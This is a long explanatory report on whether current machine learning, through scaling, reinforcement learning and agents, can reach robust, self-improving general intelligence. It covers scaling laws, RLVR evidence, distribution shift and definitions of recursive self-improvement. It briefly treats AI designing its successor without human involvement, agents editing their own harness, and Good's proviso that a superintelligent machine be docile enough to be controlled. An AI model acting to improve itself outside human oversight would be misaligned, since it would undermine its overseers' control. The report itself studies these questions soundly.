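# Is current machine learning a route to robust, self-improving general intelligence?

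## The claim and the terms of the dispute

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Its dominant form since about 2012 has been deep learning, which uses neural networks made of many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units to reduce the network's errors. Deep learning underlies every large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means using bigger networks, more data and more computing power while keeping the method broadly the same.

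Some researchers expect current machine learning to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means the ability to do most intellectual work at the level of skilled people, and then to go further as AI systems take over improving AI. Others, including people who built the field, think the methods lack something that more scale will not supply. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. But it quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who does not expect human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has given way to a new age of research. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly the result of people using the same words for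 different things.

### How developers build and use a large language model

A developer starts with a transformer, the network design of 2017 that current frontier models all use. It contains up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which begin at random values. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, much of it from the web and from digitised books. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program compares this output with the token that really did come next. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token:

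loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

If the network gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. If it gave one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves each one a small step that way. After a very large number of these steps, the developer has a base model. It continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant, and may respond to a question with more questions.

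Skeptics sometimes dismiss the result as a machine that only predicts the next token. That description of the mechanism is correct, and Transformer accepts it, but points out that models could only come to predict as well as they now do by building up complex representations of language. The task is simple to state, but the loss formula does not specify what a network has to learn to do it well.

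Further training turns the base model into a product. Human raters, and increasingly other AI models, judge its answers, and training shifts the weights toward the kinds of answers they rate highly. The next stage is reinforcement learning from checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier (a test suite, a known answer, a proof checker) marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. This requires a way to check answers but no worked solutions. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is not enthusiastic about the technology, but he credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. He adds that models trained this way write more before reaching an answer, and that strength at tasks with an automatic check does not necessarily carry over to tasks without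 one.

When training ends, the developer freezes the weights. A conversation with a user leaves them as they were.

Most of the systems at issue today are agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as an LLM-based system that repeatedly takes in the state of its surroundings and chooses an action until it meets a stopping condition. The software around the model is called the harness, and it holds the standing instructions, tool descriptions, memory files and stopping rules. When the model outputs a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model receives next. A model can therefore fix a program it failed to fix on the first try, even though its weights haven't changed, because the error message is now part of its input. Since a harness consists of ordinary text and code, an agent can also edit its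 own, which Chen and colleagues consider the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

### Generality, robustness and self-improvement

The optimistic claim combines three claims, about generality, robustness and self-improvement. Generality means competence across most intellectual work. Robustness means continuing to perform correctly when inputs are altered, unfamiliar or chosen by an adversary. Reliability is a related but less demanding property, the rate at which a system completes ordinary tasks correctly without human help. Self-improvement means that AI helps produce better AI, which can then contribute more.

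Driving shows that a machine can have one of the first two without much of the other. Transformer compares a human learner, who needs 50 hours of supervised driving in Florida, with two kinds of machine. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. It carries passengers through city traffic, but it cannot write an article, and it still occasionally drives in circles for no clear reason. Language models have been trained on practically everything ever written about driving and can discuss any of it, but they cannot drive a car. Waymo's system is largely dependable in a single field but has no generality, while language models have breadth but often fail to complete long, multi-step tasks.

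Self-improvement is also separable from general capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as raising scores on tests of AI research and development, from the "broad" ones that most economically valuable work needs. In their models, AI can rapidly get better at optimising AI while barely becoming more useful elsewhere. One can also imagine a system that handles most office work but is poor at deciding which research is worth doing. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reports something close to this in *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, the report says, but large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

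So a result that supports one of the three claims may not support the other two. A record score on a mathematics test is weak evidence that a model could still solve the problems if someone reworded them, and an increase in the code a company's engineers ship does not show that its models are general.

### What "deep learning alone" can mean

Skeptics commonly say that deep learning alone will not get there. "Alone" has at least three readings, each wider than the one above it:

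1. **Scale only.** Larger pre-trained models, with more text and more computing power, and nothing else.
2. **Current practice.** Pre-trained networks plus reinforcement learning, tools, a harness and verifiers.
3. **Learned core.** Any system whose central component gets its abilities from gradient descent, whatever its design and whatever its data.

Evidence against the scale-only reading does not refute either of the two wider ones, but an argument that no learned core could be enough would refute all three. If agents built by current practice succeed, that does not prove right someone who said in 2021 that bigger pre-trained models were all anyone needed.

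The best-known skeptical text shows how easily the readings can be confused. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued partly from the errors that networks make on unfamiliar inputs. The title refers to deep learning as a whole. He proposed "hybrid AI", which combines networks with symbol manipulation, the application of explicit rules to explicit codes that all ordinary software relies on. More than three years later, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus described his target as the idea that general intelligence would come simply from scaling language models, and in an interview with Communications of the ACM he said the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. Many others, including LeCun and Sutskever, now agree with him on this scale-only reading. But the laboratories have themselves added reinforcement learning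 and tools to pre-training, so someone who expects current practice to succeed can accept his point without changing any forecasts.

Proponents most often cite an older text, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argues that because the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially, a method that can use more computation will eventually overtake one that relies on expert knowledge. In his account, building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and it can end up holding back progress. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he thinks search and learning are the two methods that scale without evident limit.

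*The Bitter Lesson* is only partly about deep learning, and it is not about language models. Sutton points out that the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, and that learning played no big role. He also wrote that he wanted agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. That aim fits awkwardly with training on human writing, and he has since become a critic of language models. His evidence is a series of historical contests between methods, which bears on which approach tends to win but leaves open how capable that approach can become.

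The trouble with "alone" is clear from how Sutton and Marcus describe the game of Go. Sutton counts computer Go as a victory for search and learning over human expertise. Marcus counts AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the game, as a victory for hybrids, since it combined neural networks with a symbolic tree search and neither would have been enough by itself. They agree on how Go programs came to win but classify the method differently. The same disagreement arises over a present-day agent that answers an arithmetic question by writing and running a short program. By Marcus's account of what software does, the agent manipulates symbols and is therefore a hybrid. Its developers would call it a language model with a tool. Both camps can therefore count a correct answer as a success for their own approach.

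Sutton's essay suggests asking how much task-specific knowledge people had to build into such a system by hand, which is a more useful question than whether the system is "really" deep learning. A code interpreter or a general search procedure helps with thousands of tasks, whereas hand-written rules for reading an X-ray help with only one. If progress needs only general additions, that favours the proponents, whatever the resulting system is called.

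LeCun is skeptical of scaling language models but favors systems with a learned core, so he should not be counted as an opponent of deep learning. His proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), is a trained neural network that predicts a compressed, abstract version of what comes next instead of the next word or pixel. According to Transformer, a robot running one version of JEPA moved, on command, objects it had never seen before.

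For 2026, the relevant meaning of "current machine learning" is current practice together with its direct extensions. In this report, "proponents" expect these to be enough to reach robust, self-improving general intelligence, and "skeptics" doubt it. Even Anthropic, which has commercial reasons for confidence, calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the research judgement that its models lack.

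### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The idea of a machine that improves machines is older than any of these methods. The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell its makers how to control it. The writer Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good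 thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

The weak point is "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better one might improve on itself only slightly, or the next step might take a long time. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which states that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues show that if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if the work has to wait for computing power, data or people, the premise fails and the machines keep improving without an explosion.

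Definitions have multiplied since Good. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects some thirty texts, most of which coined terms that nobody else took up. A research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorts current usage of "recursive self-improvement" into three senses.

In its loosest sense, self-improvement means any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. According to METR, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, use the term this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, gives a typical version in which AI helps with its own research and development, the resulting better systems help more, and so on. In that account, full autonomy makes an explosive outcome more likely but isn't part of the definition.

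Favaro and Clark use the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. They write that "we are not there yet". Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert requires the self-improvement loop to be closed, to amplify itself, and to keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break these conditions and proposes calling what is under way "lossy self-improvement" instead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets a threshold at the point where a small gain in AI research ability adds enough future research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This threshold resembles the point in an epidemic where each infected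 person infects more than one other, and it does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

This last sense requires growth faster than exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If a capability doubles every seven months forever, the absolute gains become huge, but growth is not accelerating in the relevant sense. Acceleration means that the doubling time itself shrinks. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the time keeps halving, the infinite series adds up to 24 months, so in theory the quantity becomes infinite after two years. If they instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), growth still speeds up without limit, but the series has no finite sum, so the quantity stays finite on every date. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the first pattern. Their wider term, "self-sustaining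 acceleration", covers both, provided that the speed-up needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. A real process could follow either pattern for a while and then reach a bottleneck.

Recursive self-improvement also has an older, narrower meaning. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, had in mind in 2008 a program that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Present systems have no special insight into their own weights. They do AI research much as human researchers do, by curating data and tuning settings, often for a different model. Lermen thinks this makes the feedback slower and a sudden take-off less certain. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. *From AGI to ASI* uses the word only to mean that the process refers back to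 itself, so what improves is the whole arrangement of models, people, computers and tests that produces the next model.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Whether this means recursive self-improvement is already in progress depends on the definition. It does on the any-feedback definition, but not on Favaro and Clark's, because people still choose the problems and judge the results. The figure doesn't show whether each generation of models speeds up the next by more than the last one did, so it can't settle the question on the faster-than-exponential definition. Neither of these two stricter definitions implies the other, since a fully automated laboratory could slow down as ideas ran out, and progress could accelerate for years at a laboratory where people remained in charge.

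From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense of AI improving AI, so that the better AI makes further improvement easier. "Full automation" means AI building its successor without human involvement, and "self-sustaining acceleration" means progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contributions, without faster growth in people or hardware.

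## What more data, computing power and reinforcement learning deliver

Laboratories now use computing power for pre-training, for the reinforcement learning that follows it, and for the reasoning a model writes out each time someone uses it. Researchers have a formula that predicts the gains from pre-training, but for the other two uses they have mostly experiments, and they disagree about what those experiments mean.

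### The pre-training scaling law

Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recorded the loss each one ended with. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a single equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because human text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and it shrinks as the network grows. The term B/D^b is the loss added by training on a limited sample of text.

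*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the published constants as A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34, b = 0.28 and E = 1.69. The best-known model from the project, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for those values, and about 1.81 for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement takes a hundred times as much. It raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the right token from about 14.4% to about 16.3%.

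*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) revised the constants. It recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the equation. The new curve matched the points far better. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed exponents had made the published equation fit even worse. The table works through the same example with both sets of constants.

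| Part of the loss | Published, 70bn / 1.4tn | Published, 700bn / 14tn | Re-estimated, 70bn / 1.4tn | Re-estimated, 700bn / 14tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Limited model size | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Under either fit, a hundredfold increase in computing power removes half or slightly more of the loss that scaling can still remove, and the next hundredfold removes about half of what is left. The two fits differ most in the floor, E, and the gap between their floors (0.13) is as large as the whole gain in the published example. Nobody can observe E directly. It is estimated by extending the curve to infinite size, so a forecast of the next training run is more reliable than any estimate of how near models are to the limit.

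### What a lower loss leaves open

Developers could immediately use the formula to decide how to divide a computing budget between parameters and text. Earlier work had put most of any extra computing power into bigger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by giving Chinchilla the same computing budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained on about a quarter as much text. By the published formula, the change reduced loss by only about 0.05, but the score on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, rose from 60.0% to 67.6%.

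The gains were uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy without worked examples in the prompt rose from 29.5% to 43.6%. The equation does not predict this pattern, because the loss is an average over all text. If an ability affected one token in 10,000, a model that went from giving the right token a 1% chance to a 99% chance in all those places would have acquired the ability almost completely, but its average loss would fall by less than 0.0005. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) treats loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on tasks. The scaling law therefore supports the claim that bigger runs will keep improving prediction, but it does not show which abilities models will gain, or when.

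### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model directly to succeed at tasks. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

The dominant algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the two successes score +0.75 and the six failures −0.25, before some rescaling. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more probable and every token in the failed ones less probable, with a limit on how far one update can go. The updated model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

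This procedure has two weaknesses. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. And because the reward applies to the whole attempt, a lucky answer reached by bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. Developers can reduce both weaknesses with finer rewards, for example by counting how many tests a program passes or by checking the intermediate steps.

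### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering does thousands of times more computation than one that answers immediately. Each new token can also draw on the intermediate results already written. This lets the model split a problem into parts, detect that a result contradicts an earlier one, and try another approach. Reinforcement learning strengthens this behavior whenever longer reasoning leads to more answers that pass the check used in training.

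The user's software can also use extra computing power to sample many separate answers, then take the most common one or pass them all to a verifier. Repetition can achieve a lot if a verifier is available. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested small models on a hard graph-colouring task. Their starting model solved 12% of the problems in a single attempt, and solved all of them at least once within 2,048 attempts. Without a verifier, a user would have no sure way to pick out the right answer from those attempts.

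Both methods raise performance without changing any weights, and both charge for it on every use, whereas the cost of training comes once.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

The graph-colouring result also shows how hard it is to decide what a model "can" do. Reinforcement learning raised the model's single-attempt score on that task from 12% to 96%, which could be described either as a new ability or as more reliable use of an ability it already had.

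Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second description. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an answer that appears in only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

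Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible. Yue and colleagues also checked the base model's reasoning by hand on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, does not take a model beyond what its base model can already do. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise performance at every number of attempts.

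Wu and colleagues compared models question by question and allowed many more attempts, up to 16,384 on some puzzles. After reinforcement learning, one model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 new questions but could no longer solve 175 that its predecessor could. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that two more small models also gained accuracy without gaining coverage.

#### The objection to the yardstick

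In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept these measurements but dispute the inference. They point out that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further training on it cannot raise that figure, but narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can hurt performance on other problems. In one of their runs, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

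They also found that after ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but could no longer solve a larger number of others. Wu and colleagues had found much the same, with 48 problems gained and 175 lost. These results are evidence against both the claim that reinforcement learning never adds anything and the assumption that it only adds.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises another objection to the measure. It proposes counting an attempt only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and concludes that the training does encourage correct reasoning. The hand checks by Yue and colleagues partly answer this objection, though they covered only a few problems.

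#### Tasks on which the base model scores zero

More direct evidence comes from tasks invented so that pre-training could not have covered them. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a new miniature programming language. A model of 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case passed before switching to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and by the end it solved all of them.

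*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a smaller effect in a model that navigates mazes from images. The base model solved none of the two-turn mazes in 512 attempts, and after training it solved about 10% of them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a model trained on arithmetic puzzles, excluding every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C and the longer puzzles that build on that form. The trained model learned to produce the form anyway. Its base model could write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

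Other experiments also found that models struggle to combine skills they have learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. They stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that learned to solve chains of three to five sub-problems, but only if it had first seen worked examples of chains of two. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could solve every sub-problem.

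#### How the findings fit together

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to explain the conflict by controlling all of their models' training data. They pre-trained small networks, of 100 million parameters, on synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, pass@128 never improved, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues describe such problems as being at the model's "edge of competence". Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed, brought no consistent gain.

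*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between a base model having the component skills for a task and having a realistic chance of combining them into a complete solution. If the model has both, reinforcement learning makes its existing successes more frequent. If it has the skills but complete solutions are too rare, reinforcement learning can stall. This happened in Qu's tests on three small models until they were trained on some supervised examples of combining the skills. If the model lacks the skills themselves, the developer has to supply them in another way first.

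Qu's account fits most of the evidence, including the robot puzzles, where partial credit led the model to solutions that sampling could not find. It also somewhat weakens the claim that reinforcement learning "creates" abilities. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so strictly speaking the base model can already produce any correct answer. In practice, an ability counts as new if no feasible amount of sampling from the base model would find the correct answers. By that standard, reinforcement learning has produced new abilities in small models, but these are mostly close to what the models could already do and often required help from the experimenter.

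It is less certain whether this holds for the strongest systems, because the models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters and most faced short, self-contained problems. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 low-level skills before and after reinforcement learning in an 8-billion-parameter model that worked in a computer terminal. Skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare, and training mainly changed how the agent selected and combined skills. Such changes can still improve performance a lot, since much skilled work consists of choosing the right familiar step at the right time.

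### What the whole recipe had delivered by late 2026

Outsiders can seldom tell how much of a frontier model's performance comes from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, but they can measure the combined result. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one scale. The index allows an old model to be compared with a new one even if they were never given the same test. Its units have no natural meaning, so only differences between scores are informative.

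According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 on its release in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167. The frontier therefore rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by nearly 25 in the next 21. Epoch estimates that progress after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before. Its later data, up to September 2026, show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress sped up at roughly the time when laboratories began to scale reinforcement learning, and two years later it had not visibly slowed.

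FrontierMath, also from Epoch, is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The later score is on a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, which Epoch issued in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction can explain only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would correspond to about 9% on the sound ones.

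Some results now go beyond tests with known answers. *From AGI to ASI* lists, among the work of AI systems in 2026, a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning only improves test-taking. They do not settle the narrower dispute about base models, because nobody outside the laboratory can measure how often the base model would have found the same proofs.

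### Are the returns diminishing?

Under the scaling law, returns diminish in one sense, because each equal reduction in loss requires a larger multiple of computing power than the one before. If abilities follow the same pattern, steady progress requires exponentially growing computing power.

The supply of text is a second constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion. If useful text ran out at 14 trillion tokens, the larger amount in the worked example, a network of 700 billion parameters trained on all of it would have 0.069 of removable loss left, according to the re-estimated constants. Enlarging the network without limit would remove only 0.037 of that. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that developers may get around the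 shortage with data that models generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Progress would then depend more heavily on reinforcement learning, and so on how much computing power it requires.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power for the information it provides. During pre-training, the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, one pass-or-fail verdict covers an entire attempt, which could run to 8,192 tokens in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. The verdict carries at most one bit of information, and when only 1% of attempts succeed, it carries about 0.08 of a bit on average. Longer tasks require more computation for each bit. According to a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Partial credit and checks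 on intermediate steps extract more information from each attempt, so his argument is weaker for programming and formal proof, where such checks are easy to make, but it mostly holds for tasks where nobody can check the steps.

Ilya Sutskever's remark about a return to an "age of research" also belongs to this case, although he claims less than people sometimes attribute to him. Transformer quotes him as saying that 2012 to 2020 was an earlier age of research and that the new one comes "with big computers". He doubts that scaling up the current recipe is the best use of those computers, but he could still think that computing power matters a great deal.

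The inputs to machine learning have nevertheless grown quickly. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these multiply "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty. The gain from algorithms comes from research in Sutskever's sense, and some of it came from the scaling law itself. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that dividing budgets as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. *From AGI to ASI* also cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen between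 5-fold and 13-fold a year.

If effective compute grows about tenfold a year and Epoch's index rises about 14 points a year, then each tenfold increase in compute adds about 14 points, which is a logarithmic return. Skeptics are right that each step takes far more compute than the last, and proponents are right that the measured trend has not slowed. They disagree about how long the inputs can keep multiplying. Of the three inputs, investment is the most likely to slow, since no industry can increase its spending 2.5-fold every year for long. If spending stopped growing and the other two kept their pace, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, and the index would rise by about 9 points a year if each tenfold increase still added 14. This is a rough estimate on an arbitrary scale, but it suggests that progress would slow rather than stop.

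### Fields without a verifier

Almost all of this progress shows up on tasks whose answers someone can check. Much intellectual work is hard to check, because no program can tell whether a business plan is wise or a line of research is worth two years of work, and human judges often disagree or have to wait a long time to find out. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the standard method "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming" and proposes that models learn to reason from expert demonstrations instead.

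Proponents can answer that good habits transfer between fields. A model that has learned to check its work and abandon a failing approach might do both in a legal memo as readily as in a proof. The terminal-agent study supports this somewhat, since a better way of choosing among existing skills could help in any field where the base model has those skills. The experiments on transfer are less encouraging. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models coped well with harder versions and new combinations of features but did poorly when the physics called for a different kind of solution. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between problems with the same logic but different settings, such as animals in a zoo and teachers in a school. When 0.1% or less of the pre-training data came from the new setting, reinforcement learning failed to transfer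 the skill. With 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems.

That threshold is low, and pre-training on much of the web probably meets it for law or business strategy. But in both experiments the new tasks still had right answers, and Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct answers in both the old and new settings. That reward isn't available in a field without a verifier, and the lack of clear answers also makes any improvement hard to measure. Favaro and Clark report that Claude carries out well-specified experiments at a skilled level but lags in choosing goals, as one would expect if the transfer were only partial, though this is one company's account of its own model. The 97.6% on FrontierMath is therefore strong evidence about mathematics but much weaker evidence about judgement.

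## Failures on altered and adversarial inputs

Skeptics think that models fail on reworded questions, and on inputs that an opponent designed to confuse them, because of the way neural networks learn. Their argument, known as the argument from distribution shift, has three premises:

1. Training fits a network to the distribution of its training examples, that is, to the kinds of input they contain and how often each kind occurs. Good performance is assured only on inputs like those.
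2. The world keeps producing inputs that are unlike them.
3. More data covers some of the missing cases but always leaves others out.

The conclusion is that more data moves the failures without removing them.

The first premise has a mathematical form. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, prove a bound that reads, in simplified form:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as examples are added

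B is the largest possible loss on one input, and Δ is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound loosens as Δ grows, as the skeptics' argument requires, but it is only an upper limit. Once Δ reaches one half, any loss up to the maximum is consistent with the bound, so failure on unfamiliar inputs is possible but not implied. A network that had learned the correct rule would make no errors at any value of Δ. The skeptics' argument therefore depends on whether networks learn rules or only something that matches the rules on familiar inputs, and only experiments can settle that.

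The conclusion can also refer to either average-case or worst-case failure. Average-case failure is how often a system goes wrong on the inputs it ordinarily receives, and worst-case failure is whether someone can find an input that makes it go wrong. More data could make average-case failures too rare to matter without improving the worst case. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls current models "very jagged" but expects them soon to manage almost any intellectual task done on a computer, which is mainly a claim about the average case.

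### Marcus's case for symbols

Marcus has made the distribution-shift argument since 1998. In an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he describes training small networks to output the number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. They could copy some unseen even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so two rules fit every training example equally well: "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0". A person would assume the first rule, but training gave the networks no basis for choosing it over the second.

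Marcus concludes that networks are good at interpolating between examples and poor at extrapolating beyond them. An explicit rule such as f(x) = x does not have this problem because it applies to any value of the variable x, so he wants hybrids of networks and symbol manipulation. In *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, he also calls for more innate constraints, which designers build in before learning starts. Such constraints could favour "copy every digit" when the training data fit more than one rule. He told Hoffmann that the combination would not by itself produce a system that can observe something and work out how it functions.

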